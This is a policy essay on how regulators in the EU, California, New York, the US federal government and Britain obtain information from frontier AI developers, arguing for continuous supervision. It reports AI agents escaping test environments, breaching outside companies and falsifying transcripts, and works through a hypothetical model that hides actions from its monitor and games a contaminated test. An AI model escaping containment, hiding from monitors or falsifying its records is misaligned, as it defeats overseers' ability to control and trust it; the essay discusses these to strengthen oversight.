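Article 55 of the Act then requires the company to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the risks, which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks.

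The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. The Commission warns in its guidelines that companies outside the Code may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

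Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and, for each model, a report explaining why the company considers the risks acceptable. They don't have to publish either document in full, so the public may see only a summary. The European Commission has them submit these documents, along with incident reports, through a secure platform called EU SEND.

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

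| Type of incident | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to property, the environment, people's health or their fundamental rights | 15 days |

Until the incident is resolved, the company has to send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution. The reports have to cover the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures.

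Regulators probably learn more from the later reports than from the first. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July 2026 and announced this a day later. If the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report was due within five days, by 25 July, when officials could already have read the news. But a final report would have to explain the causes and the fixes, and OpenAI excluded its own investigation and its planned fixes from the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research.

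### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

The mildest formal power is a request for information. The European Commission's *Article 91*, an online guide to that article of the AI Act, explains that a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline. The information must also help officials assess whether the company is complying with the Act. This still allows most questions about safety, because officials can connect them to companies' duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

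If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. After that, the Commission can require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model, or recall it.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). A law-firm analysis on Mondaq adds that a company can face such a fine for ignoring a request, answering it misleadingly or obstructing an evaluation. A developer could therefore be fined for giving misleading information about a model even if the model is safe.

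None of these powers lets officials enter a laboratory and question its engineers. The AI Office can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates certain AI systems, such as products that a company builds on its own model, but Mondaq does not list those powers among the ones for models. An inspection of a product might turn up records about the underlying model, but nobody has tried this yet.

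### The first requests

OpenAI and Anthropic had already briefed the Commission on their incidents by 31 July, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August, but sources disagree on the day. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right because a Commission spokesman quoted in Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, confirmed the requests on 26 August. The error may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, on the weekend of the 29th. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which is consistent with the spokesman's statement.

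Accounts also differ on how many companies received each set of questions. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies got questions about copyright and training data, in addition to those that got questions about safety. But Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that on 1 September the Commission's spokesman gave "more than thirty" as the total for both subjects. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Virkkunen's later breakdown of about 10 companies with the most advanced models, which got the safety questions, and about 20 that got the copyright questions. It adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients.

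The safety questions covered how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, how they monitor its use after release, and what access outside evaluators get. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that they also covered what companies do with the evaluators' recommendations. That question is useful because a company can hire an excellent evaluator and then ignore the findings.

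The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about how binding they were. When the AI Office investigates an AI system, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for giving a misleading answer. For models, Mondaq describes requests as legally binding and lists fines for ignoring them. The difference hasn't mattered so far, because every company replied, as Virkkunen confirmed in Lisbon on 9 November to four Portuguese journalists, including one from Diário de Notícias (*Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). She said her officials were still analysing the replies.

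### What the incident reports left out

At the same meeting, Virkkunen said the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices since.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed incident reports, as the Act requires. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture. Officials had learned of some cases from the press. She added that these and other companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

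This is the best evidence so far on how reporting duties compare with requests for information. A duty to report each incident gives officials separate reports, but does not require anyone to add them up or explain what they have in common. The Commission had to make a further request just to get a count. According to Euronews reporting relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the two companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and formal requests followed.

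The process was slow, though. The November questions came 109 days after OpenAI had linked its models to Hugging Face and 96 days after the Commission gained the power to ask. The delay may have been shorter, because Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who date the Commission's questions about the incidents to October, though they may have meant an earlier letter. Either way, officials were still asking basic questions in the autumn about events that had been front-page news in July.

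Both companies had replied by early December. Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

Any formal case will face a dispute over the Act's scope. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Constantin reports that lawyers therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover what happens in testing. The breaches at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's three victims all began in tests.

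A Commission official says in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. On this reading, officials gain authority only once containment has failed. Bloomberg's sources describe another possible argument, that the incidents amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That would let officials examine what the company did before the escape.

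The Commission has some support for a broad view in its own guidelines, where it anticipates requests for model access "throughout the entire model lifecycle". That view is plausible for a model that a company later releases, but much less so for one that never leaves the company, such as OpenAI's unreleased prototype in the Hugging Face case. GPT-5.6 Sol would be easier to bring under the Act.

No court has decided whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only in-house. If the lawyers who think it doesn't are right, a company could avoid European oversight of a model by not releasing it, and the Act would be weakest for the systems outsiders know least about. The Act also gives companies until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, but this matters less because few of those models are still near the frontier.

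### The Commission's own test facilities

In May, the Commission had not decided who would handle OpenAI's cyber model. It is now building its own secure test environments so that it won't have to rely only on what companies tell it, according to etailment, a German trade publication relaying a report by the technology site Heise. etailment adds that the Commission is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this but did not say which models it would test. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its evaluations.

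Secure facilities would remove one of the better reasons companies have for refusing access. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model before the formal powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Some access was therefore possible by agreement, but Article 92 would allow the Commission to require it.

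Staffing may be the tighter limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when enforcement began. That is fewer than four for each company that received safety questions, and these people also have other work. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Virkkunen said that the models had become harder to assess and that assessing them properly takes first-rate experts and enough time. By early December the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92, so nobody knows how it would cope with one.

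### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Large developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security from the safety frameworks they publish, but must describe what they removed and why. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

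Most of these incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun, but a developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls. This applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion might qualify, since some agents falsified parts of their transcripts during a test of hacking skill that was not designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could argue that the falsifications were small and did not raise the risk of a catastrophe. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because California exempts these reports from public records requests.

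The breach of Australia's Medicare portal probably falls outside the law because nobody was hurt. If the law had covered it, OpenAI would have had until 27 August, 15 days after its security team recorded the breach, to report it to an emergency office in California. The reporting duty would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

Large developers also send California's office confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries cover models that a company may never release, which in one respect puts the office ahead of EU regulators. But developers summarize their own assessments, and SB 53 doesn't let the office demand the assessments themselves, inspect the company or test the model. The law also doesn't require outside audits, which Illinois has adopted.

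The state's Attorney General can sue a company that breaks the law, and could use general investigative powers to obtain documents. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Here is how that compares with the highest EU fine, if a euro and a dollar are treated as equal:

| Company's annual revenue | Highest EU fine | Highest California penalty for one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 15 million (3%) | 1 million (0.2%) |
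| 10 billion | 300 million (3%) | 1 million (0.01%) |
| 50 billion | 1.5 billion (3%) | 1 million (0.002%) |

A company could commit several violations at once, and a lawsuit by the state would be embarrassing however small the penalty. Still, a large developer is unlikely to delay a product to avoid a penalty it earns back in minutes or hours.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires more detailed frameworks than California's law and sets a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours. Kodama and Chen describe the two laws as otherwise quite similar. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee developers, and that repeat violations could cost up to $3 million. The department already examines banks and insurers, so the new office will have colleagues who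 are used to requesting documents. The act seems closer to California's model of receiving reports than to the EU's powers to demand documents and test models.

California's whistleblower protections help officials learn some of what they can't demand. Staff who assess or manage risk may tell the Attorney General or federal authorities about a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and the company may not punish them for it. Any employee in California can also report a violation of the law, such as a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk. The EU has an online tool for similar reports to the AI Office. An employee who makes a report can tell officials which document to ask for, but legislators can't count on anyone coming forward.

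### Federal powers, past and present

The US government had its own reporting scheme for a little over a year. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the government on their training of powerful models, who owned and held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests. It initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

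In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made this reporting quarterly and required companies to answer the department's follow-up questions. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A president can end such a scheme alone, but ending California's would take an act of the legislature or a federal law that overrides it.

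On 30 September 2026 an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks and started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents and testimony, which is more than California's emergency office can do. But it works under general laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, so its lawyers can more easily justify asking whether a company misled its customers about safety than asking about a dangerous model the company has never sold or advertised. Once the investigation ends, the companies have no continuing duty to give the FTC information.

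### A fuller design for reporting

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) outlined a possible reporting scheme based on the decisions people have to make. They wanted reports to alert governments and experts to new risks, help developers learn from one another, and give policymakers enough understanding to write sensible rules. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, so the proposal came partly from within the industry.

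Under their design, information on development, such as upcoming training runs, goes only to governments, because rivals could exploit it. Information on risks and safeguards also goes to independent experts and to other developers that file reports themselves, which gives companies a reason to take part. Some information is hard to classify as one or the other. A new method for making a model follow instructions, for example, is a safeguard but also improves the product, so a company may not want competitors to read about it.

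The scheme covers near misses, meaning failures that could have caused harm but didn't, and cases in which a company's safety procedures did not work or the company did not follow them. In both respects it covers more than California's rules do. OpenAI's internal compromise of 5 July would have been an obvious incident to report to other developers, but neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires officials to pass such warnings on to them.

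Kolt and colleagues also say that a government body should receive such reports only if it is independent, can keep them secure, can understand them and has the authority to act. By this standard, California's choice of an emergency office seems odd. The office can coordinate responses to disasters such as wildfires, but it has no obvious expertise in AI models and no power to make a developer change anything. The AI Office has the authority but perhaps too few people. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending different reports to different agencies, so that biosecurity specialists, for instance, would see the ones about biological risks.

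### Whether reports turn into paperwork

The main objection to these duties is that companies will learn to meet the formal requirements without informing regulators. Legislators decide which questions to ask, and the questions stay the same as the technology changes. Lawyers edit each answer until it contains nothing awkward, and officials accept it because it arrived on time. The government may then be worse off than before, because it has a complete set of documents and wrongly believes it is informed.

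How much this matters depends on what officials can do when a report looks thin. Suppose a developer's 80-page internal assessment records three occasions when agents reached the internet against instructions, but the company sends officials a one-page summary that describes the risk from internal use as low. A California official would have no power under SB 53 to order the company to hand over the full assessment. The official could ask for it or try to interest the Attorney General. An EU official, if the AI Act covered the model, could demand the full assessment and then the logs for the three occasions, and could test the model if the answers were still unsatisfactory. A company that knows officials can do this has more reason to write a candid summary.

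So the objection is fairly strong against California's law and weaker against the EU's. Events in 2026 partly support this. The incident reports the Commission received were incomplete, as the critics would expect, but it could respond by asking for the number of incidents, their location and their causes.

But the official in this example has to suspect something before asking for the other 79 pages, and a well-written summary gives no cause for suspicion. The Commission knew to ask about escaped agents because the companies had announced the largest breaches and journalists had found others. Otherwise, officials would have had only the reports. A power to demand documents also doesn't let officials sit in on the meeting where managers decide whether to continue an evaluation, and an answer that arrives weeks later comes too late to change that decision.

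Routine reports are useful because they sometimes give officials the first hint of a problem. Companies have to describe their safeguards in the same terms each time, so an official can compare this quarter's report with the last one, or one developer's with another's, and notice that a section has become shorter. The duty to report also forces someone inside the company to find out what happened, and a false answer can bring a penalty, while silence under a voluntary pledge would not. Officials get these benefits only if they have time to read the reports.

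## Supervision as standing access combined with discretion to act

Wills bases his proposal for AI supervision on giving supervisors access to a company's internal reports and discretion to act on what they read. Supervisors would already be reading these reports when trouble started, so they would not have to wait for the company to answer a formal request.

A legislature would establish supervision by prohibiting certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer agrees to be supervised. A company that refused to give supervisors access to its files would lose the right to train such models, which should be a far stronger deterrent than California's $1 million penalty. Developers would send supervisors regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors could ask for more information whenever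 something concerned them.

At first, Wills expects supervisors mainly to learn, and to pass good safety practices from one developer to another. He wants governments to hold off on rigid rules because many of the most serious risks are still speculative, though he wrote this before the breaches of 2026. If supervisors found a serious problem, they could respond in steps:

| Step | What the supervisor does | What a mistaken decision costs the developer |
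|---|---|---|
| Informal guidance | Suggests a change, such as a safeguard that works at another company | Very little, since it can decline |
| Required change | Orders the company to alter a practice or a model | Staff time, and perhaps a weaker product |
| Delay | Holds up a deployment until the company fixes the problem | Weeks or months of sales, and possibly its lead |
| Revocation | Withdraws the company's licence | Its frontier business |

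Wills expects companies to cooperate partly because openness can earn them lighter oversight. The severe steps can therefore be useful even if supervisors rarely take them. For example, a company is more likely to track down a missing log if the supervisor requesting it can delay the company's next release.

### Three conditions for using it

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the academic article behind his proposal, Wills recommends supervision only when no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the dangers of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He argues that frontier AI qualifies because nothing else can reduce the risks without stifling innovation.

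The first condition is the hardest to meet, since one adequate alternative would defeat the case. Wills objects to fixed rules because the technology changes too fast for them. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act illustrates the problem. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after a serious incident. But as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the company must offer the system to others. The Hugging Face breach appears to meet neither requirement, since it began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

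OpenAI could have used both points to argue that the law didn't apply. The government might have replied that the agents had left the test by the time they attacked a real company, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The example shows how easily drafters can write a definition that misses even an event in the news at the time. It doesn't prove that rules can't work, because legislators could fix the wording. Some rules also stay useful longer than others. A duty to keep tamper-proof logs would probably still make sense in five years, whereas a required score on a particular test might be useless in one.

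A broad standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, goes out of date more slowly, but somebody has to decide what it requires. Courts usually do so after the harm has happened, and Wills doubts that ordinary liability can deal with society-wide risks, such as the misuse of a model to develop weapons. Officials who decide in advance need to know what the company is doing, so they end up doing much of a supervisor's work. The EU already combines a broad duty to reduce systemic risks with a power to demand documents. This makes the EU's approach the closest alternative to supervision. Its main weaknesses so far have been slowness and doubt about whether it covers models a company never releases.

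Private auditors could provide flexibility without a large new agency. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, favours the FRONTIER Act for this reason. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the House in July 2026. It would license private organisations to judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate, instead of writing technical standards into law. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that no independent private market for such checks exists yet. It wants the government to do the checking first, gradually hand the work to private auditors if a market develops, and always keep the authority to act. An auditor with good access could learn as much as a supervisor, but couldn't delay a release.

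Wills's main complaint about company commitments is that they let the company decide whether to deploy a risky model. Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause supports his complaint, as does companies' uneven record on the White House commitments.

Each alternative therefore lacks something, but a government could combine them. Incident reports, licensed auditors and European-style powers to demand documents would cover much of what supervisors do. The combination would be weakest when a company has to make a decision quickly. On 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the evaluation, there was no incident to report yet, and outsiders had no reason to request documents. How far frontier AI meets Wills's first condition depends largely on how often such decisions matter.

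### The danger of discretion

Wills's second condition is that the benefits of supervision outweigh the dangers of official discretion. The dangers he lists include arbitrary or biased decisions, uncertainty about how to comply, and officials who become too deferential to the industry or too hard on it. The American government's June 2026 order to Anthropic, which was not based on any published standard, is a recent example of what companies fear.

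That episode can also support the case for supervision, because the government was already exercising discretion over frontier models but lacked knowledge that would have helped it do so well. If officials had followed Anthropic's safeguards for a year, they would have been better able to judge whether one jailbreak was a narrow flaw or a sign of something worse, though they might still have overreacted.

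Legislators can limit the most drastic powers. The FRONTIER Act includes an emergency power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to a section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the developer could seek a fast hearing at which the government would have to justify its order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so a company would know who could issue such an order.

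These limits work well for a rare, formal order. They are less effective for less formal steps, such as a supervisor suggesting by phone that a release might wait two weeks. The company may well comply to stay on good terms, leaving no order to appeal and nothing for Congress to read. Requiring supervisors to record all such advice in writing would help, though it would make the advice somewhat more formal and slower to give.

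### Why a dedicated team should watch continuously

Officials with these powers could still visit each company only once a year. The first argument for having a team follow a single company continuously is that this makes the system harder to game. A company that knows the questions in advance can prepare good answers and neglect everything else, but it can't prepare nearly as well for a team that may ask about anything. Gaming remains possible because employees can still talk privately, but it takes more effort and requires more people to take part.

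Frontier developers are also complicated, each with its own software, testing methods and ways of settling disagreements. An official who has followed a company for two years knows which dashboard the engineers actually use and which manager tends to raise objections. Someone visiting for a week would spend most of it finding this out.

Infrequent visits are riskier because AI advances quickly. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber task that models can complete grows almost sixfold between annual examinations and by more than half between quarterly ones. Problems inside a company can develop even faster. The Hugging Face intrusion began only two weeks after OpenAI's security alert of 27 June, so even a regulator visiting monthly might not have visited between the two.

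Continuous supervision is expensive, so governments reserve it for a few industries. It makes sense only if an accident could do extreme harm and there are few companies to supervise. Both are true of frontier AI now, with perhaps five developers at or near the frontier. If training such models became cheap enough for fifty companies, a government would have to supervise the most dangerous ones closely and settle for reports from the rest. Governments may have chosen this approach for banks and nuclear plants partly because accidents there frighten voters, so its use in those industries doesn't prove that it is worth the money.

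Officials can pay continuous attention to a company without working in its office or watching everything. Most of their information would come from frequent reports, automatic alerts and regular meetings in which they ask managers to explain recent decisions. Occasionally they would examine one topic thoroughly, such as the security of model weights. They could also examine the same topic at every developer at once, which would reveal any company with unusually weak protection.

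### Starting with the company's own risk management

Bank supervisors usually begin by asking whether a bank has a sound process for finding and controlling its risks. They examine the risks themselves when the process looks weak or the answers are inconsistent. A supervisor of an AI developer would likewise start by reading the safety framework, checking who can stop a test or a release, and finding out what happened the last time someone tried to.

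One reason for this order is that nobody could check everything. Anthropic's review after the Hugging Face breach covered 141,006 test runs. At five minutes each, 20 officials working full time would need nearly 15 weeks to read them all. Anthropic found its three breaches in about a day, presumably because software did most of the reading. Supervisors would mostly have to rely on the company's own searches, so they need to know how well those searches work.

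The other reason is that supervision leaves responsibility with the company. If officials approved every model, a company could blame them when one went wrong, and its own safety team might check less carefully. Under supervision, the company has to make the case that a model is safe, and supervisors can ask for whatever evidence its safety team relied on.

A company with excellent procedures on paper may still have a dangerous model. Random checks would reduce this risk. Suppose a company reports 200 test results in a quarter and 10 of them are wrong. If supervisors choose 20 of the tests at random and repeat them, they have about a two-in-three chance of picking at least one with a wrong result. They would then have grounds to look at the rest.

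### A surprising result, step by step

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model hides its actions from the software that monitors it. The previous model did so in 40 of 1,000 test runs and the new one in only 2, which the developer reports as a great improvement. It plans to let the new model start working on its internal code in two weeks.

The supervisors are pleased but curious, since a twentyfold drop is unusual. Training may have made the model more honest, or the model may have learned to recognise the test. They ask how the safety team explained the result and who reviewed it. Then they ask for logs from a small internal trial, in which the monitoring software flagged 150 of 10,000 sessions for the same behaviour, compared with about 20 expected at the rate in the test.

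The gap doesn't prove anything yet, because the tasks in the trial were different and the software may have flagged harmless sessions. The supervisors interview the people who built the test, and one engineer mentions that transcripts from an earlier version of the test had ended up in the training data. The supervisors ask the developer to repeat the test with new scenarios while they watch, and this time the model hides its actions in 18 of 1,000 runs.

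| Evidence | Cases of hidden actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model, original test | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |
| New model, original test | 2 of 1,000 | 0.2% |
| New model, internal trial | 150 of 10,000 | 1.5% |
| New model, rewritten test | 18 of 1,000 | 1.8% |

The new model seems better than the old one, but its real rate is probably about nine times what the company reported. The supervisors' next step depends on what else they have learned. If the monitoring software caught the behaviour every time and the sessions involved trivial tasks, they might just advise the company to correct its report and retire the old test. If nobody at the company can explain what the model was hiding, they could delay the internal deployment until somebody can, or allow it but restrict the model to systems that hold no passwords or model weights.

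An official who received only the developer's summary would have had no reason to question the 0.2% figure, and an outside tester running the original test would have confirmed it. The engineer's remark and the trial logs gave supervisors reason to doubt it, and both were available only inside the company. In many other cases, the logs would match the test results and the supervisors would end their inquiry after a day or two.

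### How many supervisors it would take

In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At that rate, supervising five frontier developers would take 75 to 100 people. Supervising ten, roughly the number that received the European Commission's safety questions, would take 150 to 200, at least four times the staff of the AI Office's evaluation unit when enforcement began.

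The cost of supervision looks manageable. If each supervisor cost $500,000 a year, including computing and support, 100 of them would cost $50 million, half of what the House draft of June 2026 would authorise for CAISI. Financial regulators often charge such costs to the companies they oversee. If five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $10 million, or 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

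Hiring would be harder. The teams would need people who can read training logs, experts in biological weapons or computer security, and experienced examiners who can tell when a manager is avoiding a question. Developers would offer most of the technical staff far higher salaries. Wills suggests that governments compete by offering public service and real decision-making power, which will attract some people. A regulator could also share its scarcest specialists, such as pathogen experts, between teams instead of hiring one for each.

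The figure for banks is only a rough guide. An AI developer has far fewer employees and branches than a large bank, which suggests that supervising it would take fewer examiners, but examiners also know much less about what to look for in an AI developer.

### Proposals in Congress

On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes federal requirements for safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, with "strong government oversight and due process". Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties. The government could stop a model that posed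 a serious and immediate danger, and states could adopt stronger protections.

This would be a large step towards federal oversight, but the announcement doesn't mention standing access to internal documents, meetings or staff. The powers it describes are routine reporting and an emergency stop, and most of the steps on Wills's ladder lie between the two. In the example above, a rate of 1.8% would probably not have counted as an immediate danger, and officials might never have learned of it. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the forthcoming text, so they could add such powers.

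Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed something closer to Wills's ban on unsupervised development. Every AI company would need a charter to operate, an idea taken from the oversight of national banks (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Charter fees would fund a new authority, high-risk systems would need approval before release, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The framework would also reserve board seats for unions, separate AI models from infrastructure, and keep AI companies out of banking and retail. Wills warns that a supervisor's remit may grow until the supervisor loses sight of the most serious risks, and Jayapal's authority would start with a very wide remit. Companies worth $1 billion or more would have to get their charters from Congress, which would make decisions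 about the most important developers political from the beginning.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that leaves officials much less discretion. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report that, under the draft, only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The model would have to pose an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. These conditions would protect companies from a repeat of June 2026. They would also have prevented officials from acting on the early warnings at OpenAI, because nobody could have shown at the time that a disaster of that size was imminent.

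Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that his outline for legislation includes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, and government authority to block unsafe models. He also suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors. These measures would cover internal use, which most of the other bills neglect.

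*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, both short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress. Legislators would need such contacts less if an agency had standing access to the companies.

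### A British programme for data protection

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, has already supervised AI developers for privacy, though not for catastrophic risk. In 2025 it set up a programme covering 11 developers, which it chose for their share of the British market, likelihood of breaking the law and use of riskier training data. It paused its work with xAI when it opened a formal investigation into the company's Grok system, leaving Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI in the programme.

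According to a performance report by the ICO (2026), the regulator sent the companies a request for information, studied their written answers and then discussed its remaining concerns with them. It also had stronger powers, including fines. The same report records a £14.47 million fine for Reddit over its use of children's data.

The ICO published its results on 8 October 2026. All ten developers had made or promised changes. They agreed to explain more clearly how they use personal data, make it easier for people to exercise their rights, and assess their safeguards more rigorously. *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), an article by the British law firm TLT, reports that companies had previously used vague statements, such as that training data "may incidentally include personal data", and had not shown that they needed all the data they collected.

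Some of these improvements are still promises, but unlike the White House commitments, they are being checked by a regulator with the power to fine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* quotes the ICO as saying it will keep working with developers that "engage constructively". The ICO opened a formal investigation into xAI instead, with the drawback that cooperative work stopped once the investigation began.

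Many of the companies did not sufficiently understand whether their own training data contained personal data, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. The ICO could at least tell them to find out, and could say publicly that a model's complexity was no excuse.

Other questions remained open. Privacy law gives extra protection to "special category" data, such as information about health or religion, which is hard to find and remove from a huge training set. Hunton, another law firm, reports in *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI* that the legal exceptions are unlikely to cover all of this data. Whether a trained model itself contains personal data has to be decided case by case. The ICO acknowledged that current training practices make complying with the law technically difficult, and raised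 the problem with the government.

The programme is modest evidence for supervision, because the ICO got changes from ten large developers, including a Chinese one, without fining any of them. But none of those changes required a company to hold back a model, and the ICO worked mainly from written answers over more than a year. A supervisor for catastrophic risk would have to move faster and ask for larger concessions.

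### Supervising without an agreed measure of safety

Bank supervisors can compare a bank's capital with a required minimum, and nuclear regulators can estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core, but AI has no equivalent measure. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, makes this criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, whose main requirements depend on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that nobody can say how much testing is enough to call a model safe. It concludes that the government should license private verifiers to develop the science, instead of paying CAISI to run the tests.

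The lack of a measure doesn't favour private verifiers over supervisors, because a verifier also needs something to verify against. The problem is worst for fixed rules, because a legislature would have to write down a pass mark that nobody can justify.

Even without an agreed measure of safety, supervisors can check whether a company followed its own framework, whether its evidence supports its claims, and whether its rivals take a precaution that it doesn't. In the example of the hidden actions, people could see that 0.2% was wrong without deciding what rate would be safe. The ICO likewise pressed developers to justify their use of personal data before anyone had settled whether a model contains any. As supervisors compare more cases, they may also help work out what a better measure would be.

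The objection is much stronger when supervisors want to stop something. Suppose they and the company agree that the true rate is 1.8%, but the supervisors think this is too high for a model with access to the company's code, and the company thinks it is fine. Neither side can point to an accepted limit, so a judge would have trouble deciding who was right, and a different team of supervisors might have allowed the model.

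Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring more justification for stronger steps. Supervisors would need no particular justification to ask a question or repeat a test. To delay a deployment, they would have to give written reasons and name the evidence that would change their minds, and the delay would expire after, say, 30 days unless they renewed it. The company would at least know what it had to show, although the supervisors would still choose the standard.

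## How supervision has worked in banking, nuclear power and aviation

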